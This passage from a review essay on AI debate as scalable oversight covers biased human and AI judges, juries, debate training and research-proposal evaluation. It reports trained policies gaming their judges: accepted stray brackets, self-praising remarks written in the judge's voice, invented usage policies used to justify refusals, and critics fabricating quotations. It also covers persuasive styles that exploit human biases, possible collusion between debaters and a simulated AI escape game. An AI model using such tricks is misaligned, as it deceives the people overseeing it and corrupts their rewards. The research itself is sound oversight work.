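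Another comparison suggests that very weak judges may struggle with opposing arguments. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two AI advisers either debated or worked through their disagreement step by step towards a shared answer. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as advisers, the weakest judges did 6.3% better on average with the collaborative format, while two stronger groups of judges did 3.7% and 2.8% better with debate. This is a concern for debate because it is designed for judges much weaker than the debaters. However, Irving and colleagues warned that two systems rewarded together in training could collude on the same lie.

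Elasky and colleagues had only five pairs of models, and they describe their condition for when debate helps as a hypothesis. They recommend that developers measure whether the critic beats the judge before relying on debate. They could measure this themselves because they had tests for the programs and solutions to the puzzles. For a research proposal or an essay, a developer would need another way to compare the two.

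## Debate when the judge is biased

The judge in the ledger example only had to look up one line. In most real debates, the last step requires judgement, and people bring their existing beliefs to it. Recchia and colleagues found that people who read a single AI answer became surer of it even when it was wrong. A debate at least shows the judge the opposing case, but it also gives a dishonest debater several turns to exploit the judge's beliefs and habits.

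Three teams have tested this with human judges and AI debaters. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used a subject on which people already held strong views. Carro and colleagues, whose review of earlier experiments appears in the previous section, chose topics that few people know much about. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) used detective stories and had one debater argue in a deliberately persuasive style.

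| | Rahman and colleagues | Carro and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | COVID-19 claims | Little-known science and technology | Four detective stories |
| Judges | 68 people, half of them sceptics | 507 people, about half with a false belief about the topic | 369 people |
| Debates per judge | About nine | One | One |
| What they measured | Accuracy before and after | Accuracy before and after | How far a style moved the verdict |
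| Main result | 63.2% → 70.1% | 41.3% → 57.6% | 8.6 points towards the side using the style |

### Sceptics and COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues screened 650 people and picked 68 as judges, 34 with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against journal articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical masks. Each judge said whether a claim was true, followed three rounds of debate in which they could question both sides, and then answered again. In the consultancy sessions, the adviser argued for the correct side about half the time. GPT-4o played all the debaters and advisers, and had sources to cite.

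| Judges | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Both groups gained about seven points from debate. Mainstream judges finished 15.2 points higher with debate than with consultancy, a clear difference. For sceptics the gap was 4.7 points, which is not significant (p = 0.2, meaning chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in five). One caption in the paper marks the sceptics' gap as significant, but the results text does not.

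Much of the mainstream gap comes from mainstream judges' poor results in consultancy. When the adviser argued for the wrong answer, mainstream judges who had started with the right one kept it only 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for sceptics. These mainstream judges gave up correct answers too readily, which is almost the opposite of clinging to a belief. In debate, where someone defended the right answer, mainstream judges switched from right to wrong in 8.6% of sessions, compared with 22.9% in consultancy.

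Debate also kept judges' confidence closer to their accuracy than consultancy did, where judges heard only one adviser. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between a person's stated confidence and the outcome. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, which is worse than if they had said 50% every time.

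The experiment was a weaker test of whether debate corrects bias than it may seem, because there was not much bias to correct. Before any help, the sceptics were nearly as accurate as the mainstream judges, so their general distrust had not misled them much about particular claims.

### People who know little about the topic

Carro and colleagues wrote questions where a false general belief would lead people towards a wrong answer. They picked ten developments, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror molecules (mirror images of the molecules found in living things), and wrote ten pairs of statements about each. For example, someone who thinks no aircraft can reliably fly faster than sound will find it hard to believe that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and is more likely to accept the false alternative that the government funded research into such flights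 and gave up. People's answers matched their general belief about two thirds of the time.

The researchers wanted equal numbers of people with true and false general beliefs. Where one group was too large, they removed some of its responses at random. Each person read one debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. Each side had three turns of up to 100 words.

Of the 92 people who simply judged a debate, 38 were right beforehand and 53 afterwards. Nineteen changed from wrong to right, and four from right to wrong. In the consultancy group of 80, the number who were right fell from 41 to 39, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

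The rise from 41.3% to 57.6% is significant, but it starts from a low figure. Guessing between the two statements would give 50%, and the consultancy group started at 51.3%. Two other groups also read a debate and answered again before discussing it. Their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points, but neither gain was significant. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48% to 59%, so ten points is probably a better estimate of the benefit than sixteen.

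Among the 92, those with a false general belief improved the most, from 20% to 44%, while the others improved from 62% to 70%. The groups were too small for either gain to be significant by itself. Even after the debate, most people who began with the false belief still chose the false statement.

Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a question about a different part of the same topic, which tested whether the debate had changed their wider view. They were right 58.4% of the time, close to the result for people asked about the debate itself but not reliably better than guessing.

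The researchers wrote the statements, and no outside expert checked them. One item treats the printing of human organs as already achieved, but whether that is true depends on what counts as an organ. The questions were also simple and factual, so a judge needed information more than the ability to follow a long argument.

### AI models as judges

Carro and colleagues also gave the same debates to weaker AI judges. The table shows results for models that had no instructions about what to believe.

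| AI judge | Before debate | After debate | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

Gemma, a very small model, did no better than guessing once it had read the arguments.

To imitate biased people, the researchers also told models to hold a true or a false general belief about each topic. With a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 13.1% of the time before the debate and 8.1% after it. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved the most, but only from 3.5% to 20.2%. The researchers instructed each model to answer from its assigned viewpoint, but to revise it if the arguments were strong enough. The results may therefore reflect how models handle conflicting instructions more than how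 they respond to evidence.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. Most of the human judges did not know the facts, while the AI judges had probably been trained on them and so had less to gain from debate. This fits the results in the previous section, where debate helped most when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not.

The accuracy of AI judges also depends on how researchers set them up. Rahman and colleagues gave AI judges detailed human personas, including views on COVID-19, and these judges were 78.5% accurate after debates. AI judges without personas were 69.8% accurate, about the same as people.

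### The pull of a persuasive style

In Liu and colleagues' experiment, two AI debaters argued about a short mystery that the judge had not read. One accused the real culprit, and the other accused an innocent suspect, chosen because many readers of the original story had suspected them. Both debaters had to keep to the facts of the story.

In some debates both sides argued plainly. In the others, one side used a style meant to exploit a known weakness in human judgement, such as attachment to first impressions, tolerance of faulty logic, or respect for technical language and length. The truthful side used each style in half of these debates and the untruthful side used it in the other half, so the researchers could measure the effect of the style separately from the effect of arguing for the truth.

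Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the debater who used the style, with a 95% interval of 2.9 to 14.2. If a plain debate would have split the judges evenly, 58.6% would now side with that debater. All four styles seemed to help, by 7.1 to 11.1 points, but none of the effects was significant by itself. The study had too few judges to show whether one style works better than another.

Liu and colleagues first showed each debate to six AI models. They kept it only if at least one model moved towards the side using the style and none moved away, and otherwise generated a new version. Unselected debates in these styles might therefore have less effect on people. But training a debater would involve a similar selection, because training reinforces whatever wins.

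The judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second. Liu and colleagues attribute this difference to speaking order, but they fixed the order for each story. The truthful side opened in two stories and replied in the other two, so the two in which it opened may simply have been easier mysteries.

When asked after their verdicts, only 30% of judges could say which side had used a persuasive style. Those judges had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the rest. Teaching judges to recognise such styles might therefore help, but people may also find it easier to see bias in an argument they have already rejected. Judges who explained their verdicts in terms of physical evidence, rather than a suspect's motive or opportunity, were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others who gave reasons. Nobody has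 tested whether telling judges to focus on physical evidence would make them more accurate.

### Why both results can be true

Two papers from October 2026 measured different things, though their conclusions sound opposed: "Humans correct their judgments through debate" and "debate is compromised by cognitive biases". Carro and colleagues compared people's accuracy before and after a debate. Liu and colleagues measured how far a verdict moves when one side changes its style. They did not ask judges what they thought beforehand, so their experiment cannot show whether the debates helped.

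Both effects can occur in the same debate. Suppose 41% of people would choose the right answer unaided, and 58% after a plain debate. With a pull of 8.6 points, about 67% would choose it if the truthful side used the persuasive style, and about 49% if the other side did. Both figures are above 41%, so the debate helps either way, but accuracy changes by 17 points depending on which side uses the style. If each side used it equally often, average accuracy would still be 58%, and a researcher who looked only at the average would miss the pull.

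The average may be enough for someone who just wants better answers. But when a developer trains debaters on the verdicts, each verdict decides which debater is rewarded, so the model will learn to use any style that wins debates regardless of which side it argues.

### Arguments that survive a judge's mistakes

A dishonest debater can win by finding one question that people tend to get wrong and steering the debate there. Researchers call this judge hacking. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) proposes rules that might let an honest debater win anyway.

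Irving, who also co-wrote the original debate proposal, assumes that people are wrong on a small share of questions and that nobody knows which ones. If x is a question drawn from some range of questions μ, then

P(people answer x wrongly) ≤ ε

where ε is a small number such as 1%. Two debaters, Alice and Bob, argue about a statement. Alice says it is true and Bob tries to refute her. As in other versions of debate, the argument narrows to small questions that a person answers.

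The new rule lets Bob choose a set of questions that make up no more than ε of the whole range. Whenever the debate reaches one of them, he can replace the person's answer with any answer he likes. These replacements represent people's real mistakes. If Alice can win whatever set Bob picks, she can also win no matter which questions people actually get wrong, provided there are no more of them than Irving assumes. With debaters of unlimited ability, she wins exactly when there is an argument for her statement that survives errors on any set of that size.

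Suppose the range contains 10,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can choose 100 for the judge to get wrong. If Alice's case is a chain of twelve steps and needs all of them, Bob can defeat it by choosing one. But suppose her case rests on 300 pieces of evidence, each a separate question for the judge, and 260 support her while 40 do not. Bob can reverse 100 of the supporting answers and she still wins, 160 to 140. Alice never finds out which questions people get wrong, so she protects her case by not depending on any small group of answers. As with the stability requirement in prover-estimator debate, some true statements lose because the only good arguments for them depend on a few points.

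The guarantee depends on which set of questions the 1% refers to. People may be wrong on only 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet, but debaters can lead them to strange questions that nobody ordinarily asks. If people are wrong on most of those, the guarantee is useless. Developers could instead define the 1% over the questions that trained debaters reach, which they can collect from the debates. They would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of these questions correctly.

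In practice, Bob's list of questions would also be far too long to write down. Irving suggests saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. Whenever the debate reaches a question, the judge asks Cliff whether to reject it, and resets him afterwards so that he cannot adapt to the argument. Testing Cliff on questions sampled from μ would show whether he rejects too many. But Cliff would need to have worked out much of his strategy before the debate began, which could be very hard.

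### Wei Dai's objection

In the comments under the post, Wei Dai asked how anyone could choose ε. Irving wants assumptions that experiments can verify, but many of the questions people would have to answer have no answer key, so an experiment cannot measure how often people get them wrong.

Wei Dai also doubted that many questions have arguments robust enough for Alice to win. His example replaces the human judge with an oracle that can correctly tell whether any computer program will eventually stop or run forever. Alice and Bob debate whether one program stops. Bob can reject the oracle's answers about that program and every other program that bears on it, because together they make up a tiny fraction of all programs. Alice then loses unless she can prove the answer herself, even though the oracle's answer is correct.

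Irving's reply dealt only with the choice of ε. On some questions, developers could pay larger, more expert teams to spend more time finding better answers, which would give some idea of how often ordinary judges go wrong. This also requires knowing the range of questions μ, which Irving says is hard. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the AI system stopped making useful progress, then lower it a little. Irving admitted that this option "isn't amazing". It shows how much human error developers can allow for while keeping the system useful, but people may still be wrong more often than that.

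Liu and colleagues' results suggest that a debater may be able to create a judge's mistakes instead of having to find them. In Irving's model, people get a given question either right or wrong, but the verdicts of Liu's judges on the same story shifted with the style of the arguments. Roger Dearnaley made a similar point in another comment, that people who are being manipulated may err in a predictable direction.

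### More than one judge

Another possible remedy is a jury, in which several people judge each debate. Voudouris (2026), a cognitive scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, proposed this in the talk *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, but warned that a jury can make errors worse if its members share the same biases.

If three jurors each err 30% of the time, independently of one another, and the majority decides, the jury errs about 22% of the time. All three are wrong 2.7% of the time (0.3³), and exactly two are wrong 18.9% of the time (3 × 0.3² × 0.7). By the same calculation, on a misleading question where each juror errs 60% of the time, the jury errs about 65% of the time, more often than any single juror.

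| Each juror errs | Majority of three errs | Majority of seven errs | Any number of jurors with identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22% | 13% | 30% |
| 60% | 65% | 71% | 60% |

Adding jurors helps on questions that most people get right and hurts on questions that most people get wrong. The average error rate can hide this harm. Suppose jurors err 20% of the time on three quarters of questions and 60% of the time on the rest, for an overall error rate of 30%. A jury of three would be wrong on about 24% of all questions, which looks like an improvement. But if a dishonest debater can steer every debate to the misleading quarter, the jury will be wrong about 65% of the time.

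When jurors tend to make the same mistakes, a jury does little either way. *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small AI models as judges, gives a formula for how much the share of mistaken jurors varies between cases:

q(1 − q) · [1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K

Here K is the number of jurors, q is how often each one errs, and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With three independent jurors (ρ = 0), this variance is a third of what it is for one juror. At ρ = 0.5 it is two thirds, and at ρ = 1 it is the same as for one juror. The study formed every possible jury of three from its five best AI judges. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time, barely more than the best single judge (89.55%), because the strongest judges shared most of their mistakes.

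Differences among human judges may be more useful. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three participants who had read the same debate, and worked out how each group would have voted. A simple majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When the researchers gave more weight to confident judges, so that one very sure person could outvote two hesitant ones, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Both gains are significant.

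These gains come from the debate and the vote together. Individuals in the same experiments reached about 59% after a debate, so voting added perhaps four to seven points, which could be chance with 72 groups. Weighting votes by confidence gave the right answer in only two more groups than a simple majority. The researchers formed the groups afterwards, so the participants never met as juries.

The same data show how voting can magnify a shared mistake. Before the debate, individuals with a false general belief were right about 28% of the time, while groups in which most members held such a belief were right only 19%. After the debate, these groups reached 42% by simple majority, still worse than guessing.

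*Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from Voudouris's institute, UK AISI, lists confidence weighting, pooling and discussion among raters as open questions. Carro and colleagues' evidence on discussion is not encouraging. Some participants discussed a debate in small groups for three to ten minutes after reading it, and their accuracy hardly changed (63.0% before and 62.2% after). Panels of copies of one AI model became significantly less accurate when they had to reach a consensus. But discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% for mixed panels of seven judges, drawn at random from five AI models. The researchers had also given those judges different personas, so it is unclear which kind of variety helped. They did not test voting with mixed panels.

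A useful jury therefore needs jurors who make different mistakes. Recruiting people from different backgrounds might help, but as the section on culture and politics showed, people from the same background often disagree, and people from different ones may share a mistake. *SLMJury* points out that choosing the best combination of AI judges requires knowing which cases each of them gets wrong. A developer can find that out on questions with an answer key, but can't check whether the same jurors also make different mistakes on questions without one.

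## Training models by debate

The debaters in the last two sections were not trained on the verdicts. Training by debate uses each verdict as a reward, so the model produces more of whatever won. A judge that rarely errs on a fixed set of answers can then err often, because training steers the model towards the answers the judge gets wrong.

Suppose a policy writes 1,000 answers and the judge labels 997 of them correctly. The other three are wrong, but the judge accepts them because they open with a confident phrase. Training rewards these answers, so the policy uses the phrase more often. Once 300 in every 1,000 answers are wrong and open with that phrase, the judge's accuracy has fallen from 99.7% to about 70%, even though the judge has not changed.

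### How a policy finds a judge's flaws

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied which flaws a policy exploits first. Their judges were AI models that compared answers to maths problems with a reference answer. Some accepted a lone curly bracket as correct. A trick like this earns reward only if the policy uses it and the judge accepts it, so the expected number of rewards per training step is

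N · p · f

where N is the number of answers in the step, p is the share of them that use the trick, and f is the chance that the judge accepts it. With 256 answers per step, a trick that the judge accepts 90% of the time but the policy uses once in 10,000 answers earns a reward about every 43 steps. A trick that the judge accepts only 30% of the time but the policy uses in 2% of answers earns 1.5 rewards per step.

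Policies exploited a trick in 12 of the main training runs, and the first trick they exploited always had the highest value of this product. That trick was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six of those runs. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers poorly predicted whether policies would exploit it. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate of two related judges (97.9% against 93.3%) in all three runs, and the other in only one. The more accurate judge accepted the bracket on 63% of problems, and the other on 13%.

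The researchers had planted these tricks in the starting policy, which otherwise hardly ever produced them. When they didn't plant the tricks, no policy exploited a judge within 300 steps. The experiment therefore helps predict which trick a policy will learn first, but not how often policies learn one in ordinary training.

All the exploitation happened on hard problems. The training method scores each of eight answers to the same problem by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the spread of the group's rewards. If the judge accepts only one of the eight, that answer scores about 2.5. If it accepts six, each scores about 0.5. A successful trick therefore influences training most when the policy can rarely solve the problem honestly.

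A stronger judge may not detect that anything has gone wrong. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained policies on general requests with no answer key, using rewards from small judges trained to imitate a larger "gold" judge. On fixed answers, judges that reasoned before scoring agreed with the gold judge only slightly more than judges that did not, but the difference was large in training. Policies trained with the non-reasoning judges began to score worse with the gold judge, while those trained with reasoning judges scored very well.

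But the policies got their high scores by learning to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that forbade it, and then declare the refusal appropriate. This also worked on GPT-4.1, the usual judge on a public benchmark. One small policy won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons on that benchmark against Gemini 2.0 Flash, a much more capable model.

### A solver, a critic and a weaker judge

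Debate might prevent this by adding a second model that is rewarded for exposing such tricks. Early attempts to train debaters used long stories from the QuALITY dataset and told each debater which answer to defend. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael reported that judges' verdicts were more accurate after the debaters were trained. An earlier attempt had found no significant gain.

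Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test at Google DeepMind, reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems and let it choose its own answers. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that was kept fixed throughout training and could solve about 67% of the test problems by itself. The model being trained started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

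In the simplest version, the policy writes a solution and the judge votes eight times on whether its final answer is correct. The reward is the share of votes in favour, so six votes give a reward of 0.75. In the debate version, the same policy also plays a critic, with different instructions. The critic reads the solution and writes a short critique before the judge votes. Its reward is one minus the solver's reward, or 0.25 in this example. Training improves the policy in both roles.

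Neither version used the known answers in training. The researchers needed them to measure accuracy and to train another copy of the policy with a verifiable reward as an approximate upper limit.

| Source of the reward | Training runs | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 72.63% |
| Judge with a critic | 4 | 74.74% |
| Answer key | 1 | 77.30% |

By the measure that Burns and colleagues used, the critic recovered this share of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key:

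(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 45%

This figure is rough because it depends on a single run with the answer key. At the lower end of that run's 95% interval, 75.85%, the share would be 66%. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.87% chance that debate's peak is truly higher than the judge's alone, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

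### After the peak

A two-point gain is small for a method that takes longer to train. The critic made a larger difference after accuracy peaked. With the judge alone, accuracy fell as training continued while the reward kept rising, but with a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak.

Finding the best moment to stop training requires the correct answers, as it did in Burns and colleagues' experiments. A developer without them sees only the reward, which doesn't show when accuracy starts to fall. That developer is better off with a method whose accuracy stays near its peak than with one whose accuracy peaks slightly higher and then declines.

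The researchers tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for verdicts unrelated to the truth:

MCC = (TP · TN − FP · FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The judge accepts TP correct solutions and FP wrong ones, and rejects TN wrong solutions and FN correct ones. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 6 of the wrong ones, the MCC is 0.74. If the judge later accepts 69 correct solutions and 25 wrong ones, the MCC falls to 0.29. The share of solutions accepted has risen from 71% to 94%, but the solver is no better at maths.

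In the experiment, the MCC fell steadily when the judge worked alone but stayed stable for much longer with a critic. The solver trained without a critic learned to write remarks in the voice of the judge or of an imaginary opponent. These remarks appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in nearly all by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

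In one problem, a boss puts nine numbered letters on a secretary's pile, one at a time and in order, and the secretary types whichever is on top. Letter 8 has been typed by lunch, and the task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters after lunch. The solver answered 128, reasoning that each of letters 1 to 7 may or may not remain and assuming that letter 9 is always typed first after lunch. But the secretary may already have typed letter 9, or it may arrive later in the afternoon, so the right answer is 704. The judge accepted the solution, which included the line "Bob can't find flaws", although Bob, the critic, took no part in that run.

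Tricks like this work on almost any problem. When the rewards came from the judge, the policy did nearly as well on new problems as on its training problems. The gap was much larger when the rewards came from the answer key. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses vary less between problems than the mathematics does. The policy might therefore learn a trick from a few problems on which the judge is easy to fool, and then use it on every problem.

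In a preliminary experiment, the policy learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge chose the better of two solutions, as most human raters do, than when it judged a single solution.

### What the critic learned

The critic also exploited the judge's bias towards long arguments. In early experiments without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton say in a blog post on the study that the solver's accuracy collapsed. They attribute part of the critic's advantage to speaking second, since it can adapt to the solution while the solver must prepare for any objection.

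The researchers therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised longer ones, though the critic could still reason privately at any length. The critic often found real errors within these limits. One solution claimed a minimum that required three positive numbers to solve an equation, and the critic pointed out that the equation had only one real solution. But it also quibbled about wording, and it used bold type and capitals to demand that the judge reject the solution. Under most versions of its instructions, it was supposed to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training it rarely did.

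A short length limit leaves a critic enough room to point out an error that fits in a sentence, but a subtle error may take longer to explain. Kenton and colleagues accept that their limits could prevent such explanations. They think debate training will, by default, teach debaters to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

Another experiment, in which researchers trained critics with the answer key, suggests that the judge also limits what a critic can achieve. A critic rewarded for labelling solutions correctly learned to do so, but one rewarded for persuading the judge of the correct verdict improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was inconsistent or seldom changed its verdict.

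When the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words, the critic began inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply helped with this weaker judge, and accuracy nearly matched that of ordinary debate with the normal judge, although both sides still used capitals for emphasis.

### Does the critic need to be trained?

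Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with concurrent work by Wells and others (2026), who also trained a solver and a critic on maths problems with a weaker AI judge. In their work, the solver also became more accurate, but the critic increasingly persuaded the judge to reject correct solutions. In longer debates, the critic sometimes agreed with a solution at first and then attacked it in the final speech.

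Accuracy can rise even with such a judge. If the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, a correct solution earns four times as much reward on average. Kenton and colleagues note that Wells's starting model could already solve most of its problems, which they think is why the team restricted its reasoning. The two studies differ in too many ways to show why the judge stayed more reliable in one, but critics learned to exploit the judge in both.

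It is unclear how much of debate's benefit comes from training the critic. Kenton and colleagues call this training essential, because in preliminary tests a critic that did not learn alongside the solver gave no improvement over the judge alone. The research group Arcadia Alignment (2026) found almost the opposite using an imitation of training that takes less compute. It sampled many solutions and critiques from Claude Sonnet 4.6, then selected those that did best with a weaker judge.

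On programming problems, selecting solutions with the judge alone lowered accuracy, and adding a critic prevented this. Also selecting the most effective critiques made almost no difference. However, the main experiment covered only 28 questions, and selection cannot reproduce a trick that a policy gradually learns to use on every problem. If an untrained critic does work as well as a trained one, developers could avoid much of the exploitation described above.

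*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, whose programming problems and logic puzzles appear in an earlier section, also used untrained critics. Debate helped three of its five pairs of models. On the programming problems, a second adviser defending its own solution could not replace the critic. An update by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, added three pairs working on mathematics. The table gives the judges' macro-F1, the measure used in the earlier experiments.

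| Debater and judge | Solution only | Solution and its author's defence | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count the first two pairs as successes because debate beat the author's defence, which brings their total to five of eight. But the gpt-oss judge did just as well when it saw only the solution, as the judge does in Kenton's simplest version. Compared with that baseline, debate helped only one of the three pairs on mathematics.

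They also suspect that their judges often just copied the critic. For the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when it was wrong. Harder questions may explain part of that difference. Still, a judge that often copies its critic would be easy to exploit once training rewards the critic for winning.

More elaborate rules may not solve this. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) trained models to play prover-estimator debate, the betting game designed to defeat obfuscated arguments. The models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into uninformative play. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the theory's incentives and the strategies reinforcement learning can find. A more capable model might do better, since the theory assumes players that find nearly the best moves and the experiment used a model with only one billion parameters.

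### When the gap in ability grows

Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash Lite are fairly close in ability. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated what happens as the gap widens. They had many AI models play four games in which an overseer tries to stop an opponent, and rated them with Elo scores, the system used in chess. The overseer's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

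where E_G is the overseer's score in that game and E_H is the opponent's. Equal scores give 50%, and a deficit of 400 points gives 9%.

The researchers then estimated the overseer's success against an opponent 400 points ahead in general ability, as measured by Chatbot Arena rankings.

| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the side arguing for the right answer | 51.7% |
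| Mafia | Identify a hidden enemy among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI system from escaping in a simulation | 9.4% |

At this gap, the debate judge is barely better than one who guesses, who would be right half the time, even though debate looks far better than the rest. Success generally fell further against stronger opponents.

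These estimates already allow for a chain of overseers, in which each model supervises a slightly stronger one and every step must succeed. A chain helps only when the game favours the overseer. Suppose the two sides are evenly matched at equal ability, and each point of general ability adds a point in the game. A single step across a 400-point gap succeeds 9% of the time. If the gap is split into two 200-point steps, each succeeds 24% of the time, so both succeed only 6% of the time. If the overseer instead has a 600-point advantage at equal ability, the single step succeeds 76% of the time, and both smaller steps succeed 83% of the time.

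Engels and colleagues found an encouraging result for debate, which is that more capable models were better judges but not noticeably better at misleading a judge. However, they prompted their debaters rather than training them. Training could make debaters much more persuasive without raising their general ability, as the solver that impersonated its judge shows.

### Human judges and questions without an answer key

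AI models judged the debates in all these training experiments. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect this to continue, because one attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens, far more than people could read each time a reward is assigned. They would have people design the rules of debate, audit the results and revise the rules.

Human judges also have weaknesses, as the previous section showed, but different tricks would probably work on them. For example, a person would soon notice if a solution contained praise for itself, written in the judge's voice. Nobody has yet tested whether a trained critic protects human judges as well as it protected Flash Lite.

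The experiments also don't show what happens with a model that is already disposed to mislead its judge. Kenton and colleagues instructed the solver to give wrong answers, and training overrode the instruction, but they call this a mild test. Brown-Cohen and Kenton warn that two misaligned debaters could collude instead of exposing each other.

Developers would also find it harder to set up the debate when questions have no answer key. They could see a critic winning nearly every time, but could not easily tell whether a 100-word limit had made the verdicts more accurate or had only kept out good objections. Kenton and colleagues could check this against known answers.

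Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful AI judge, kept out of training, in place of the missing answers. This is risky, because in the tests with invented usage policies, models trained with small judges went on to fool larger ones. A critic might expose such a trick before it spread, but the DeepMind experiments covered only mathematics.

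## Judging research that has no answer key

Some researchers hope to hand much of AI safety research over to AI models, because people may not be able to keep up with the technology. A model doing this work would have to decide, for example, which of two research proposals is more worth pursuing. Nobody can look up the answer, and carrying out both proposals could take months. The dangers they address may also come from AI systems that do not exist yet.

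### Ninety-two pairs of proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared models' choices between research proposals with those of experienced researchers. The team started with 93 proposals that people had written for a research fellowship at Anthropic, and Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that might have prompted them. The team settled on 45 questions, including some of its own, and had the model write three new proposals for each. One question was how to anticipate attacks by an AI system that nobody has designed a test for.

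Ten AI safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, judged the proposals. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The table shows how often a researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the people in the other pair; guessing would give 50%.

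| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not raise agreement overall. Only researchers who were strongly confident afterwards agreed with the other pair clearly more often than chance, and they account for 65 of the 353 comparisons. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal. 23% came from different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalise, and 21% from different views of how much importance, novelty and feasibility should count.

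For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept pairs in which one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to at most ten pairs, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. The "correct" answer to each pair is therefore one researcher's preference. To estimate how well other researchers would do, they drew scores at random from those who had not discussed the proposals with that researcher. These scores favoured the same proposal 77% of the time.

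Claude Fable 5, the best model, chose the same proposal as the researcher 60% of the time, and the worst did so about 41% of the time. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so even Fable 5 was barely better than chance. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question, although they, like the researchers, had been told not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

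Newer models have not done better. Sarah Wang repeated the test in November 2026 and found that GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance and two other new models scored near chance (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*).

The comparison between models and people in *TASTE* is not quite even. One reader of a LessWrong post about the paper commented that the researchers had discussed their judgements with each other, while the models had not. The *TASTE* team replied that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. Another reader worked out that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, so the test measures something closer to a first impression than a considered opinion, for both people and models.

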